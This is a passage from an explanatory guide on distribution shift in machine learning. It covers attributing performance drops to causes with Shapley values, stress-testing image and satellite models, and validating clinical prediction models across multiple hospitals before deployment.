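Another way to divide the drop is to ask what would happen if the changes occurred one at a time. In the X-ray example, there are four possible error rates:

| | Old relation | New relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old mix of images | 10% | 16% |
| New mix of images | 20% | 28% |

If the mix changes first, it adds 10 points to the drop and the relation adds another 8. If the relation changes first, it adds 6 points and the mix adds 12. Neither order is more correct, so *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages over all possible orders. The mix then accounts for (10 + 12) / 2 = 11 points and the relation for (8 + 6) / 2 = 7. These averages are called Shapley values, and they always add up to the whole drop. They differ slightly from the earlier 11.2 and 6.8 because the two methods weight standing and bedside images differently.

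Shapley values have the advantage of handling more than two causes. A developer could, for example, separate a change in patients' ages from a change in how vital signs depend on age. Three causes give six orders to average, and with many causes the software has to approximate the average. The software estimates combinations that never occurred, such as the old relation with the new mix, by reweighting cases from the old site.

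Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The developer knows which variables influence which, and has measured all of them. Data alone usually can't reveal this, and the same drop can have a different explanation if the influence runs the other way.
- Each of these influences can change without the others changing.
- The new site has no kind of case that was absent from the old one. If the old hospital had never taken bedside X-rays, no reweighting of its images could imitate the new mix. Cai and colleagues' method would still give an answer in that situation, but its estimate of the changed relation would apply only to standing patients.

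In their hospital example, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Midwestern patients to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew age should matter. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the performance drop by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients. This is encouraging, but the team had created the age problem themselves, and real causes are rarely this easy to guess.

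On the tumour slides in Camelyon17, the method attributed most of the drop to changes in the images. That agrees with the large gain from varying the stain during training.

### Annotators and scanners

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used Shapley values to separate differences in labelling from differences in scanning. Their models outlined brain lesions in 53 patients with multiple sclerosis, using scans from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The table shows how many points of overlap, measured by the Dice score, each cause accounted for, with the spread of the results:

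| | Due to annotation | Due to image acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| New centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

In each experiment, the larger cause was the one the team had set out to change. This suggests the method works on average, but it does not show how often annotation is the main problem when a hospital adopts a model. The spreads are also larger than the averages, so the result for a single annotator or centre could easily be the reverse.

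Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the smaller effects arose because they could not fully separate the two causes. For example, different annotators may have labelled different cases. They have yet to test the method on artificial data with a known answer. For now, a hospital should treat such a result as a reason to check its labels or scanner, not as proof of the cause.

### How often the relation changes in tabular data

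In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied Cai and colleagues' method to the census and traffic data in WhyShift, using 169 pairs of training and test sites where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A changed relation was the main cause of the drop in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction, and caused over half of the drop in 87.2% according to its results section.

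The share of the drop explained by a changed relation between inputs and outcome varied with the type of move. It was 89% when an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, but only 13% when a model of public health insurance moved from 2010 to 2017. A 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

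Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the changed relations between inputs and labels. A table of age, education and occupation leaves out the local economy, and people with the same entries may earn much less in Puerto Rico than in California. They expect such changes to be rarer in images, which usually contain most of what a reader needs to label them. Poverty maps are probably closer to the tabular case, because a photograph of a roof does not show what the household earns.

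These figures don't justify assuming that the relation has changed in a new tabular dataset. In the readmission model, the apparent change was at least partly due to a variable that had two definitions.

### Cheap checks

The first step is to compare units, definitions, missing values and software versions at both sites, to see whether the sites produce their data in the same way. This comparison would have caught both the emergency-visit error and the Sentinel-2 offset.

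**Relabelling a sample.** Neither decomposition can distinguish a change in labelling from a change in the world if it takes the labels as given. One set of readers can separate the two by labelling a mix of cases from both sites without knowing where each case came from. If the drop in the X-ray example shrinks from 18 points to 13, labelling differences caused about 5 points, which is most of the 6.8 attributed to a changed relation. With 200 images from each hospital, a 5-point difference would be close to the margin of error, so a larger sample may be necessary. Relabelling also can't correct a diagnosis that depends on a laboratory result the readers don't have.

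One check is to train a small classifier to identify the site from the model's features. If it does no better than guessing, a large change in those features is unlikely. If it succeeds, the inputs differ, but the difference may be harmless, so a measure such as the robustness index may be a better guide. Repeating the check with features from another network can help. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, features from networks pretrained without labels revealed subtle changes in X-rays better than the diagnostic model's own features did.

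One test is to cover the suspected cue, such as a hospital marker or the camera's background, and score the model again at both sites. If accuracy falls at the old site but hardly changes at the new one, the model was probably relying on that cue, as the COVID-19 models did with markers. Covering a random patch of the same size shows how much of the fall comes from the covering itself.

Recording the same thing with two devices can help show whether the equipment caused a performance drop. A pathology lab could rescan its slides on a second scanner, a wildlife team could strap two models of camera to the same tree, and a mapping team could compare images of one place taken by two satellites on nearly the same day.

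Roschewitz and colleagues' method can distinguish a change in class frequencies from a change in the images without any labels from the new site. It estimates the new frequencies from the model's outputs, resamples the old images to match, and tests whether the features still differ. With 500 new images, it correctly identified a change in frequency 85% of the time and a change of scanner or image source 89% of the time. When both had changed, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85%. It can't detect a change in labelling or in the relation between images and classes, and it doesn't measure how much the change has lowered accuracy.

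### Which repair for which cause

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data error | Definitions, units or software differ | Correct the data, then measure the drop again |
| Class frequencies | Cases within each class look the same, but their proportions differ | Recalibrate the probabilities and reset the threshold |
| Device or preparation | The same specimen gives different outputs | Harmonise the devices or images, or retrain with varied images |
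| Unfamiliar cases | Most errors are on cases that were rare in training | Label more of these cases and retrain |
| Labelling | The drop shrinks when one set of readers labels both sites | Agree on definitions and relabel |
| Changed relation | Similar cases still have different answers after relabelling | Add the missing variable, or retrain with labels from the new site |

A performance drop often has several causes at once, so it helps to estimate how much each repair would improve performance before making it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by reproducing the observed changes on older data with known labels. In tests with simulated faults, treating data errors separately from changes in the population generally improved estimates of current performance and of the gain from a repair.

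When retraining is necessary, it may be better to retrain only for the cases that need it. Singh and colleagues moved a model of public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its AUC was 0.69. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.73, while updating it only for the affected group, using demographic variables, raised it to 0.75. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. In one group that general retraining had harmed, the AUC was 0.42 after that retraining and 0.66 after the targeted update. The group was small, and the team had picked it because general retraining did badly there, so the comparison favours the targeted update. Even so, a developer should compare the old and new models group by group before replacing the old one.

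## Stress testing before deployment

Before moving a model to a new site, developers can run many of the checks that explain a performance drop, while they can still change the model. Stress tests can also reveal differences between models that don't show up on an ordinary test set.

### The same recipe and score, but a different model

A test score can't always show which rule a network has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may behave very differently elsewhere. Which one a developer gets can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

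D'Amour and colleagues describe a problem separate from a mismatch between the training data and the new site. A training procedure may be able to produce a model that works at the new site, but the usual test can't identify it. The tumour models in WILDS had this problem.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, then compared their AUCs on the standard test set (3,712 cases) and on a camera type absent from training (287 cases). The AUCs varied more on the new camera type. Scores also vary more on a smaller test set, but the difference in spread was 2.47 times its standard error, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the seed matters more on a new camera type, though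 only one was tested.

The second experiment used ten models that recognise skin conditions in photographs. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for skin type IV (on a six-step scale of skin tone and response to sunlight) varied more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03). No other skin type clearly showed this. With four independent comparisons, at least one such result would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so this evidence is weaker. D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that the skin types are also uncertain, because trained laypeople estimated them from old photographs.

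The same team trained a larger sample of models for everyday photographs, 50 ImageNet classifiers with different random seeds. Their accuracy was almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread was orders of magnitude larger on some sets of corrupted photographs. A model that performed well on one type of corruption often did not perform well on another.

### Building a stress test

A stress test should start from a specific suspicion, such as "the new clinics use a different retinal camera" or "the new cameras have a white flash". "The model may not be robust" is too vague to test. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test scores existing groups separately, a shifted test uses data from different conditions, and a contrastive test changes one thing in an input and measures how the output changes. Contrastive tests, such as the comparison of two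 slide scanners, often need no labels.

The test data should vary only the suspected cause of failure, as far as possible. Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of 200 patients with diabetic eye disease using both its old camera and a new one. The model detects the disease in 180 patients with the old camera. With the new one, it misses eight of those patients but finds two it had missed before, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%.

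The developer should decide how large a loss is acceptable before running the test, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result afterwards. The limit should depend on how the model will be used, for example on how many extra missed cases the clinic could tolerate. If the clinic sets it at 5 points, the measured loss of 3 points does not pass, because its standard error is about 1.6 points and the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 5.6, so a loss above the limit is still plausible. With 400 patients and the same rates, the upper end would be 4.8 and the model would pass. Photographing different patients with each camera would be much less efficient, with a standard error of about 3.2 points for 200 patients in each group.

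Finally, the developer should test models from several training runs. The spread in their results shows whether the training procedure reliably produces an acceptable model, but the model that the clinic will install must itself pass the tests.

Differences between runs also make it harder to show that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, write the uncertainty in a comparison of two methods as

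total variance = variance from the test sample + variance between runs of A + variance between runs of B.

More test cases reduce only the first term. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the last two terms alone give the difference a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Even on an unlimited test set, a 1-point lead would have about a one in four chance of belonging to the worse method. Sanchez and colleagues found in simulations that even a 6-point difference in accuracy was unreliable with fewer than 300 test cases.

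They took the 1-point figure from earlier studies with at most a few hundred training scans, and expect less variation between runs with larger datasets. The variation could be much greater at an unfamiliar site, as it was for the tumour models. Averaging the predictions of several runs can reduce it. In one of the studies they cite, on lymph nodes, this cut the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.024 to 0.005.

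### Where the test data come from

| Test data | What they can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real subgroups, such as one camera type or skin type | How the model does on real cases of that kind | The groups may differ in other ways, and rare ones are small |
| The same specimen or patient captured on several devices | What a change of device does to each output | Covers only the devices available, and leaves out new kinds of patient |
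| Simple corruptions, such as blur or extra brightness | Whether the model is sensitive to that alteration | The alteration may be unlike anything at the new site |
| Physical simulation of a known fault | How much performance a fault of a given size costs | Leaves out whatever the formula leaves out |
| Generated counterfactual images | What might happen if one attribute, such as the scanner, were different | The generator may get the change wrong |

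Data from several devices give the clearest evidence of how equipment affects a model, and pathology already has sets of the same slides rescanned on different scanners. Testing on real subgroups is the best way to check whether a problem affects actual cases, even if it leaves the cause unclear.

Simple corruptions are easy to test on any model. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests satellite models on six tasks under 12 types of corruption. But developers often use the same corruptions in training, which can raise a model's score on the test. Training on synthetic shifts often fails to help with real ones, and passing a synthetic test may likewise be weak evidence that a model will work at a new site.

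### Counterfactual X-rays and mammograms

A hospital may have thousands of images from a new X-ray machine but few with a confirmed diagnosis. For this situation, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a network to estimate how a patient's X-ray would have looked on another machine. It works in three steps:

1. The network encodes an X-ray as a set of hidden variables, which should capture the patient's anatomy.
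2. The tester changes the recorded scanner, for example from IDC to Philips.
3. The network rebuilds the image from the same hidden variables and the new scanner label.

The tester can then score a diagnostic model on the rebuilt images using the original diagnoses. Training the generator requires images for which the scanner or the patient's sex is recorded, but it doesn't require diagnoses.

The team checked the method against real shifts. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer, or from patients of one recorded sex, and tested them on both generated and real images of the other group. They selected real images with the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the original test set, so that differences in prevalence would not distort the comparison. In a second experiment, they trained breast density classifiers on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on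 three others. Both experiments used three types of network with three seeds each. As a baseline, the team blurred the original test images or changed their contrast, brightness, gamma or sharpness.

The table compares the change in performance that each test predicted with the real change:

| Real shift | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Counterfactual images gave the right direction |
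| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| X-ray scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

Performance can improve as well as fall when a model moves to new equipment, so a stress test should predict the direction of the change. Classifiers trained on Philips X-rays did better on IDC X-rays. Tests with counterfactual images correctly predicted this improvement, but tests with simple alterations did not.

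The method was less reliable at predicting the size of the change. For X-rays from Philips machines, its predictions of average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) were off by 0.017 on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. For IDC machines, blurring was about as accurate. On mammograms, the counterfactual images were clearly better for one of the three scanners, slightly worse for another, and barely better for the third, where they underestimated a large drop. A hospital should therefore not treat the predicted drop as an upper limit.

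There is also little evidence that the method can pick the best classifier for a new scanner. Stammel and colleagues measured agreement in ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the X-ray scanners, tau was 0.49 across nine classifiers tested on Philips images and nine tested on IDC images. Suppose every classifier in one group lost performance and every one in the other gained. A test that detected only this difference between the groups and ordered the classifiers within each group at random would average 0.53. The 0.49 could therefore come entirely from predicting which change of scanner does harm. That prediction is still useful, and tau was higher for recorded sex (0.70), but someone choosing between classifiers needs results within a single change of scanner.

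Two features of the study probably favoured the counterfactual images. The team trained the generator on images from the target scanners, so the study did not test whether the method works for a scanner that has not been used yet. They also applied each simple alteration at one fixed strength, and another strength might have matched the real change better.

### Simulated satellite faults

In their August 2026 comparison of satellite and general-purpose networks, Lehmann and colleagues also measured how simulated faults change the ranking. They trained a small classifier on the features of each of 16 networks, using clean images, then tested it on images with simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise at five grades of severity. For noise they imitated the way a detector counts light:

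noisy value = Poisson(η × true value) / η + σ × random error,

where η sets how many counts the detector records and σ is the error in reading them out. The Poisson term is a random count. If the expected count is 100, it typically varies by 10, or 10%. With a quarter of the light, the expected count is 25 and the variation is 5, or 20%, so darker images are relatively noisier.

Average accuracy over four classification datasets was 84% on clean images and fell as follows:

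| Simulated fault | Accuracy at grade 3 | Accuracy at grade 5 | Kendall's tau between clean and grade 3 rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% | About 0.4 |
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% | 0.05 |

A tau of 0.4 under moderate blur means that in 70% of pairs, the network that did better on clean images also did better on blurred ones. Under noise, the clean ranking was almost useless, but the order hardly matters there because nobody would use a model with 15% accuracy. The ranking by calibration changed even under cloud, with a tau of 0.07 at grade 3, so a buyer who needs reliable probabilities would learn almost nothing from calibration on clean images.

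These severity grades are hard to translate into practice because the team set cloud and noise levels separately for different datasets or sensors. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) instead ties its faults to the published specifications of the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. For example, it makes every band 3%, 8% or 15% too bright or too dark. Sentinel-2's specification requires an error below 5%, so a model that fails at 3% could fail on images that meet the specification, while one that fails only at 15% has some margin.

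They also found that the networks' robustness rankings depend on the fault. The ranking under loss of resolution largely reversed under a change in brightness, and one network designed to take resolution into account was the most robust to loss of resolution and the most sensitive to a change in brightness on satellite images. Several faults together could lower performance by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst of them alone.

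The May study by Stammel and colleagues checked its simulated performance changes against real ones, but the August study by Lehmann and colleagues did not. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions approximate real shift but do not replace it. Faruk and colleagues made a partial check using two overlapping infrared bands that Sentinel-2 records at different resolutions. They blurred and coarsened the sharper band, and on one dataset the blur that best matched the real coarser band was the one they had used in their moderate test. This shows that the simulated images are realistic, but it does not show that the simulated loss of accuracy matches the real loss.

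Tests on real shifts support part of the August result. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks with real changes of place, time, scale, sensor or data source. The models did about 20% worse out of distribution and were no more robust than general-purpose networks, and their ranking changed with the type of shift. But these results don't show that the networks that perform best under simulated noise will also perform best with a real new sensor.

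### What a pass or a failure means

If a realistic change to the input leaves the correct answer the same but makes the model wrong, the model has a weakness, however well it scores on other tests. The developer also knows what triggered the error, which narrows the choice of repair. For instance, Faruk and colleagues retrained classifiers on degraded images and recovered about 75% of the performance lost to noise on one dataset, although reduced resolution still lowered the score by about 20% relative to clean images.

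Before acting on a failure, the developer should check that the altered images still contain enough information to determine the correct label. Lehmann and colleagues' most severe cloud covers the whole scene, so no model can classify the land beneath it. An expert can check this simply by labelling a sample of the altered images without seeing the originals.

Passing a stress test shows only that a model can handle the change tested, at the strength tested. A retinal model that passes on a new camera may still fail on out-of-focus photographs from that camera, because the effects of the camera and the poor focus can combine. Tests that alter images but keep their labels also can't check how a model handles a change in the relationship between images and labels.

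A pass also applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer retrains it, even with the same data and settings, the new version may have learned a different rule, so the developer should repeat the stress tests before releasing it.

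## Validating at several sites

Conditions at a real site may differ in several ways at once, including ways that no stress test covered, so the next step is to test the finished model at sites that weren't used to develop it. Testing at several such sites shows how much performance varies between them, which matters most to someone planning to use the model at a new site.

### Choosing the sites

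Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, criticize teams for often choosing validation datasets because they are available. A model's results at three university hospitals that already share data with its developer may predict its performance well at a fourth university hospital but poorly at a rural clinic. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends validating on a representative sample of the population the model is meant to serve, with the same variables and outcome definition as in development.

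The validation sites should therefore differ from one another in the same ways as the places where the model will be used. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere, so a study of cancer centres alone would have somewhat overstated the models' performance at the other centres.

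A developer can list the places where the model will be used and group them by features likely to affect its performance, such as hospital type and scanner manufacturer, or habitat and type of flash for camera traps. Picking some sites at random from each group is best, because hospitals that volunteer may have tidier records and more staff than the rest. Hospitals that share scanners, software and protocols add less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

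### Leaving out one site at a time

A developer with data from several sites can estimate performance at a new one before finishing the model:

1. Set one site aside and train on the others, without using the excluded site to choose settings or thresholds.
2. Test the model at the excluded site.
3. Repeat until every site has been the test site once, and report every score.
4. Train the final model on all the sites.

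Van Calster and colleagues recommend this procedure, which statisticians call internal-external cross-validation. The first step is easy to get wrong. A site that helped to choose the settings can't also provide a fair score, so the developer has to choose them by leaving out one site at a time within each training set. With five sites and 20 candidate settings, each test site needs 4 × 20 = 80 runs to choose the settings and one more to train the chosen version, or 405 runs in all. A team that can't do that many runs could fix its settings in advance.

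The scores measure the training procedure, not the final model, which is trained on one more site and may do slightly better. Because the final model has trained on every site, scoring it requires data from a new site.

### How many cases each site needs

A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the patients. They instead decide how narrow the 95% interval around each performance measure should be, then calculate the sample size needed.

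Their example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, an outcome that 43% of patients had. One measure is the number of patients who deteriorated divided by the number the model predicted, which should be 1. If the model is well calibrated, the sample size for this ratio is

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × SE²),

where *p* is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. They wanted an interval 0.22 wide, from about 0.90 to 1.12, which requires an SE of 0.056. This gives *n* = 0.57 / (0.43 × 0.056²), or 423 patients. They repeated the exercise for three other measures:

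| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed cases / predicted cases | 0.22 | 423 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Net benefit at a 30% risk threshold, standardised | 0.2 | 407 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |

Net benefit weighs correct alerts against false ones. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out as much as they should be, and below 1 when they are too extreme. The study needs the largest of the four numbers, 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. (The line of code printed in the paper sets the first width to 0.12 instead of 0.22. Anyone who copies it will get a requirement of about 1,400 patients for that measure.)

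Under the rule of thumb, 233 patients would have been enough. In simulated studies of about that size, the observed risk for patients with the same predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to the next, compared with 5 to 15 points with 949 patients.

Rare outcomes need much larger samples. If only 5% of patients deteriorated, the same interval for the first measure would take about 6,060 patients. A wider interval might be acceptable, though, because an error of 10% in a 5% risk is only half a percentage point. If a site has a fixed number of records, the same calculation can give the interval to expect. With 200 patients and a 43% risk, it would run from about 0.85 to 1.17.

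These numbers apply to each site where calibration has to be right. If the aim is only to measure how AUC varies between sites, about 350 patients per site would be enough in this example.

### The average site and the next site

Suppose a model has AUCs of 0.90, 0.86, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.84 at five hospitals. The mean is 0.85, and a supplier might quote it with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.91. That interval describes the average hospital. A buyer wants to know about one particular hospital that is not among the five, and the interval for that is much wider:

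interval for the mean = *m* ± *t* × *s* / √*k*

interval for a new site = *m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here *m* is the mean (0.854), *s* is the standard deviation between sites (0.042), *k* is the number of sites, and *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution, which is 2.78 for five sites. The second formula gives a prediction interval of 0.854 ± 0.128, or about 0.73 to 0.98. With 50 hospitals and the same spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.84 to 0.87, but the model's AUC at a new hospital could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94.

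Pooling all the patients into one test set is worse than averaging the scores from each site, because the largest hospital then dominates the result. Pooling can also inflate the AUC if disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, as it did for the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues tested.

The formula for a new site leaves out several things:

- It treats each AUC as exact. With 50 sick and 50 healthy patients per hospital, chance alone would give the five scores a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the hospitals might hardly differ at all. A random-effects meta-analysis separates chance from real differences, and it also allows for hospitals of different sizes.
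- It ignores the fact that AUC cannot exceed 1. Doing the same calculation on the log-odds of the AUCs gives 0.69 to 0.94, which is probably more realistic.
- It assumes that the new site resembles the five as much as they resemble each other. If all five are university hospitals, the interval doesn't apply to a rural clinic.
- It says nothing about later years.

Prediction intervals for real models can be very wide, especially for calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. On average, 0.65 patients died for every death the model predicted, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice the predicted number.

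### Intensive-care models across four databases

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues applied leave-one-out testing to intensive-care records in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which appeared in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2024 as *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models*. They used 311,400 stays from four databases: AUMCdb from the Netherlands, HiRID from Switzerland, and MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States. eICU alone covers 208 hospitals. Their neural networks predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

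Models trained on one database generally did worse on the others. The largest loss was about 0.2 of AUC, when a kidney model moved from the Dutch database to eICU. Training on three databases and testing on the fourth usually reduced the loss. The table compares the resulting AUCs with those of models trained on the test database itself, for the databases where these local models scored highest and lowest:

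| Outcome | Test database | Trained on the other three | Trained locally | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.028 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.791 | 0.842 | 0.051 |
| Kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.856 | 0.885 | 0.029 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.143 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.030 |

In four of the six rows, the model trained elsewhere scored within about 0.03 of the local one. But the drop in performance for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital was large, and averaging over the databases would have partly hidden it.

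Models trained on three databases transferred roughly as well as the best model trained on one, with some exceptions for kidney injury. Pooling is therefore useful, because a developer rarely knows in advance which database will transfer best. But it did not fix calibration, and the pooled models often overestimated risk. Outcome rates varied widely between databases, with death rates from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in the Dutch database, so a new hospital would probably have to recalibrate such a model. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed for unseen sites, including CORAL and Group DRO, and none was consistently better than standard training.

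They give an example of how an outside test can mislead even when the score holds up. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, which looks like a success. A model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824, so the imported model was well below what was possible. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table because the preprint is not quite consistent.)

Four databases are too few to predict performance at a fifth. For kidney injury, the four leave-one-out AUCs were 0.856, 0.683, 0.804 and 0.835, and the formula for a new site gives an interval of 0.52 to 1.07, which is too wide to be useful. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, draws on more evidence. It reports an average AUC loss of 0.037 on outside data, but about half of the studies lost more than 0.05. Many of the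 studies used the same few datasets, so the average may not hold for other hospitals.

Other studies disagree about how much a hospital gains from a model trained elsewhere. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that a model trained across the hospitals in eICU transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained for each hospital. But *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports that models trained on many hospitals did much worse at a single children's hospital, where models trained on local data did very well. Those models predicted whether a child would need intensive care, which depends partly on how many beds and nurses the hospital has. The two results may differ because training on more hospitals helps mainly when the outcome depends on the patient's body and not on how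 the hospital works.

### Multi-site evidence for cleared devices

Buyers of medical AI often can't find out whether anyone has tested a product at several sites. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of its decision for most of the devices it authorises. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 93 of them (72%), the summary did not report a test at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, and for 12 of those the number was one or two, according to HealthITAnalytics' *FDA Evaluations of Medical AI Devices Show Limitations*.

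Reporting has improved since then. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 summaries, covering nearly all the AI devices authorised up to July 2025. The share that mentioned multi-site testing rose from 20% to more than 50%. The share that mentioned prospective testing, in which researchers collect new data for the test, stayed near 10%. The model's results for multi-site testing matched those of human readers in roughly 85% of the summaries they checked, so the rise is probably real but the exact percentages are uncertain. The device count is slightly out of date, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a higher total.

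A summary that mentions several sites is weak evidence on its own, because the sites may be similar and the summary may give only a pooled score. Summaries also often omit details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found site locations for only 127 of 691 devices cleared by 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study of any kind, while 218 were reported to have had none. A company may have run tests that the summary leaves out, so a buyer should ask the supplier for results from each site.

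### Is external validation the right standard?

Many medical researchers hold that a model must pass external validation before use. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery*, for example, calls validation on prospective data from several institutions a prerequisite for deployment.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever simply "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Their clearest example of change over time is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over ten years in Britain and Ireland, the death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A hospital that relied on an early validation would have missed this growing error, as would one that relied on AUC alone, because the AUC did not systematically decline.

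They also question whether journals should require an external validation in every paper on a new model, since developers may respond by reporting one favourable site. But they want more external validation overall, across many places and years, followed by a local study before a hospital adopts the model.

Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation with local tests before every deployment and throughout the model's use. Developers sell one model to many hospitals, and a few outside datasets can't represent them all. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order. Youssef and colleagues would therefore question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A local test also shows what staff do with the model's output, which a test on another hospital's records cannot.

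The two groups agree more than their titles suggest, since both want a local test before use and further checks afterwards. Youssef and colleagues are right that a local test is better evidence about the hospital where it is done. But a hospital choosing among ten products can't test them all, and results from other sites can narrow the list. A regulator also has to decide before most hospitals have seen the model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a sensible middle position, in which a model built for one hospital mainly needs testing there, while one intended for many hospitals needs testing at several.

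The most serious practical objection to relying on local tests is that small hospitals lack the data and staff for them. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a Dutch model that each hospital trains on its own records, and warns that this is slow and expensive and may work poorly where records are few. Testing needs less data than training, but a hospital with 30 relevant cases a year would need more than three years to collect even the 100 suggested by the rule of thumb. By then the scanner or the patients may have changed. Youssef and colleagues reply, correctly, that even a little local data can help to adapt a model, but a small sample is still a poor basis for judging whether the adapted model is safe.

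A small hospital can better estimate how well a model works there by combining its own small test with results from other hospitals. Suppose that the true AUC averages 0.85 across many hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that a local test on 20 sick and 200 healthy patients gives 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.06. The weight on the local result should be 0.04² / (0.04² + 0.06²), or about 31%, so the best estimate for this hospital is about 0.82. This works only if the other hospitals include some like this one, so developers should include small hospitals among their validation sites.

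## Testing at the site of use before going live

The last test before a model goes live uses data from the site that will use it. The steps build on each other, so they should go in this order:

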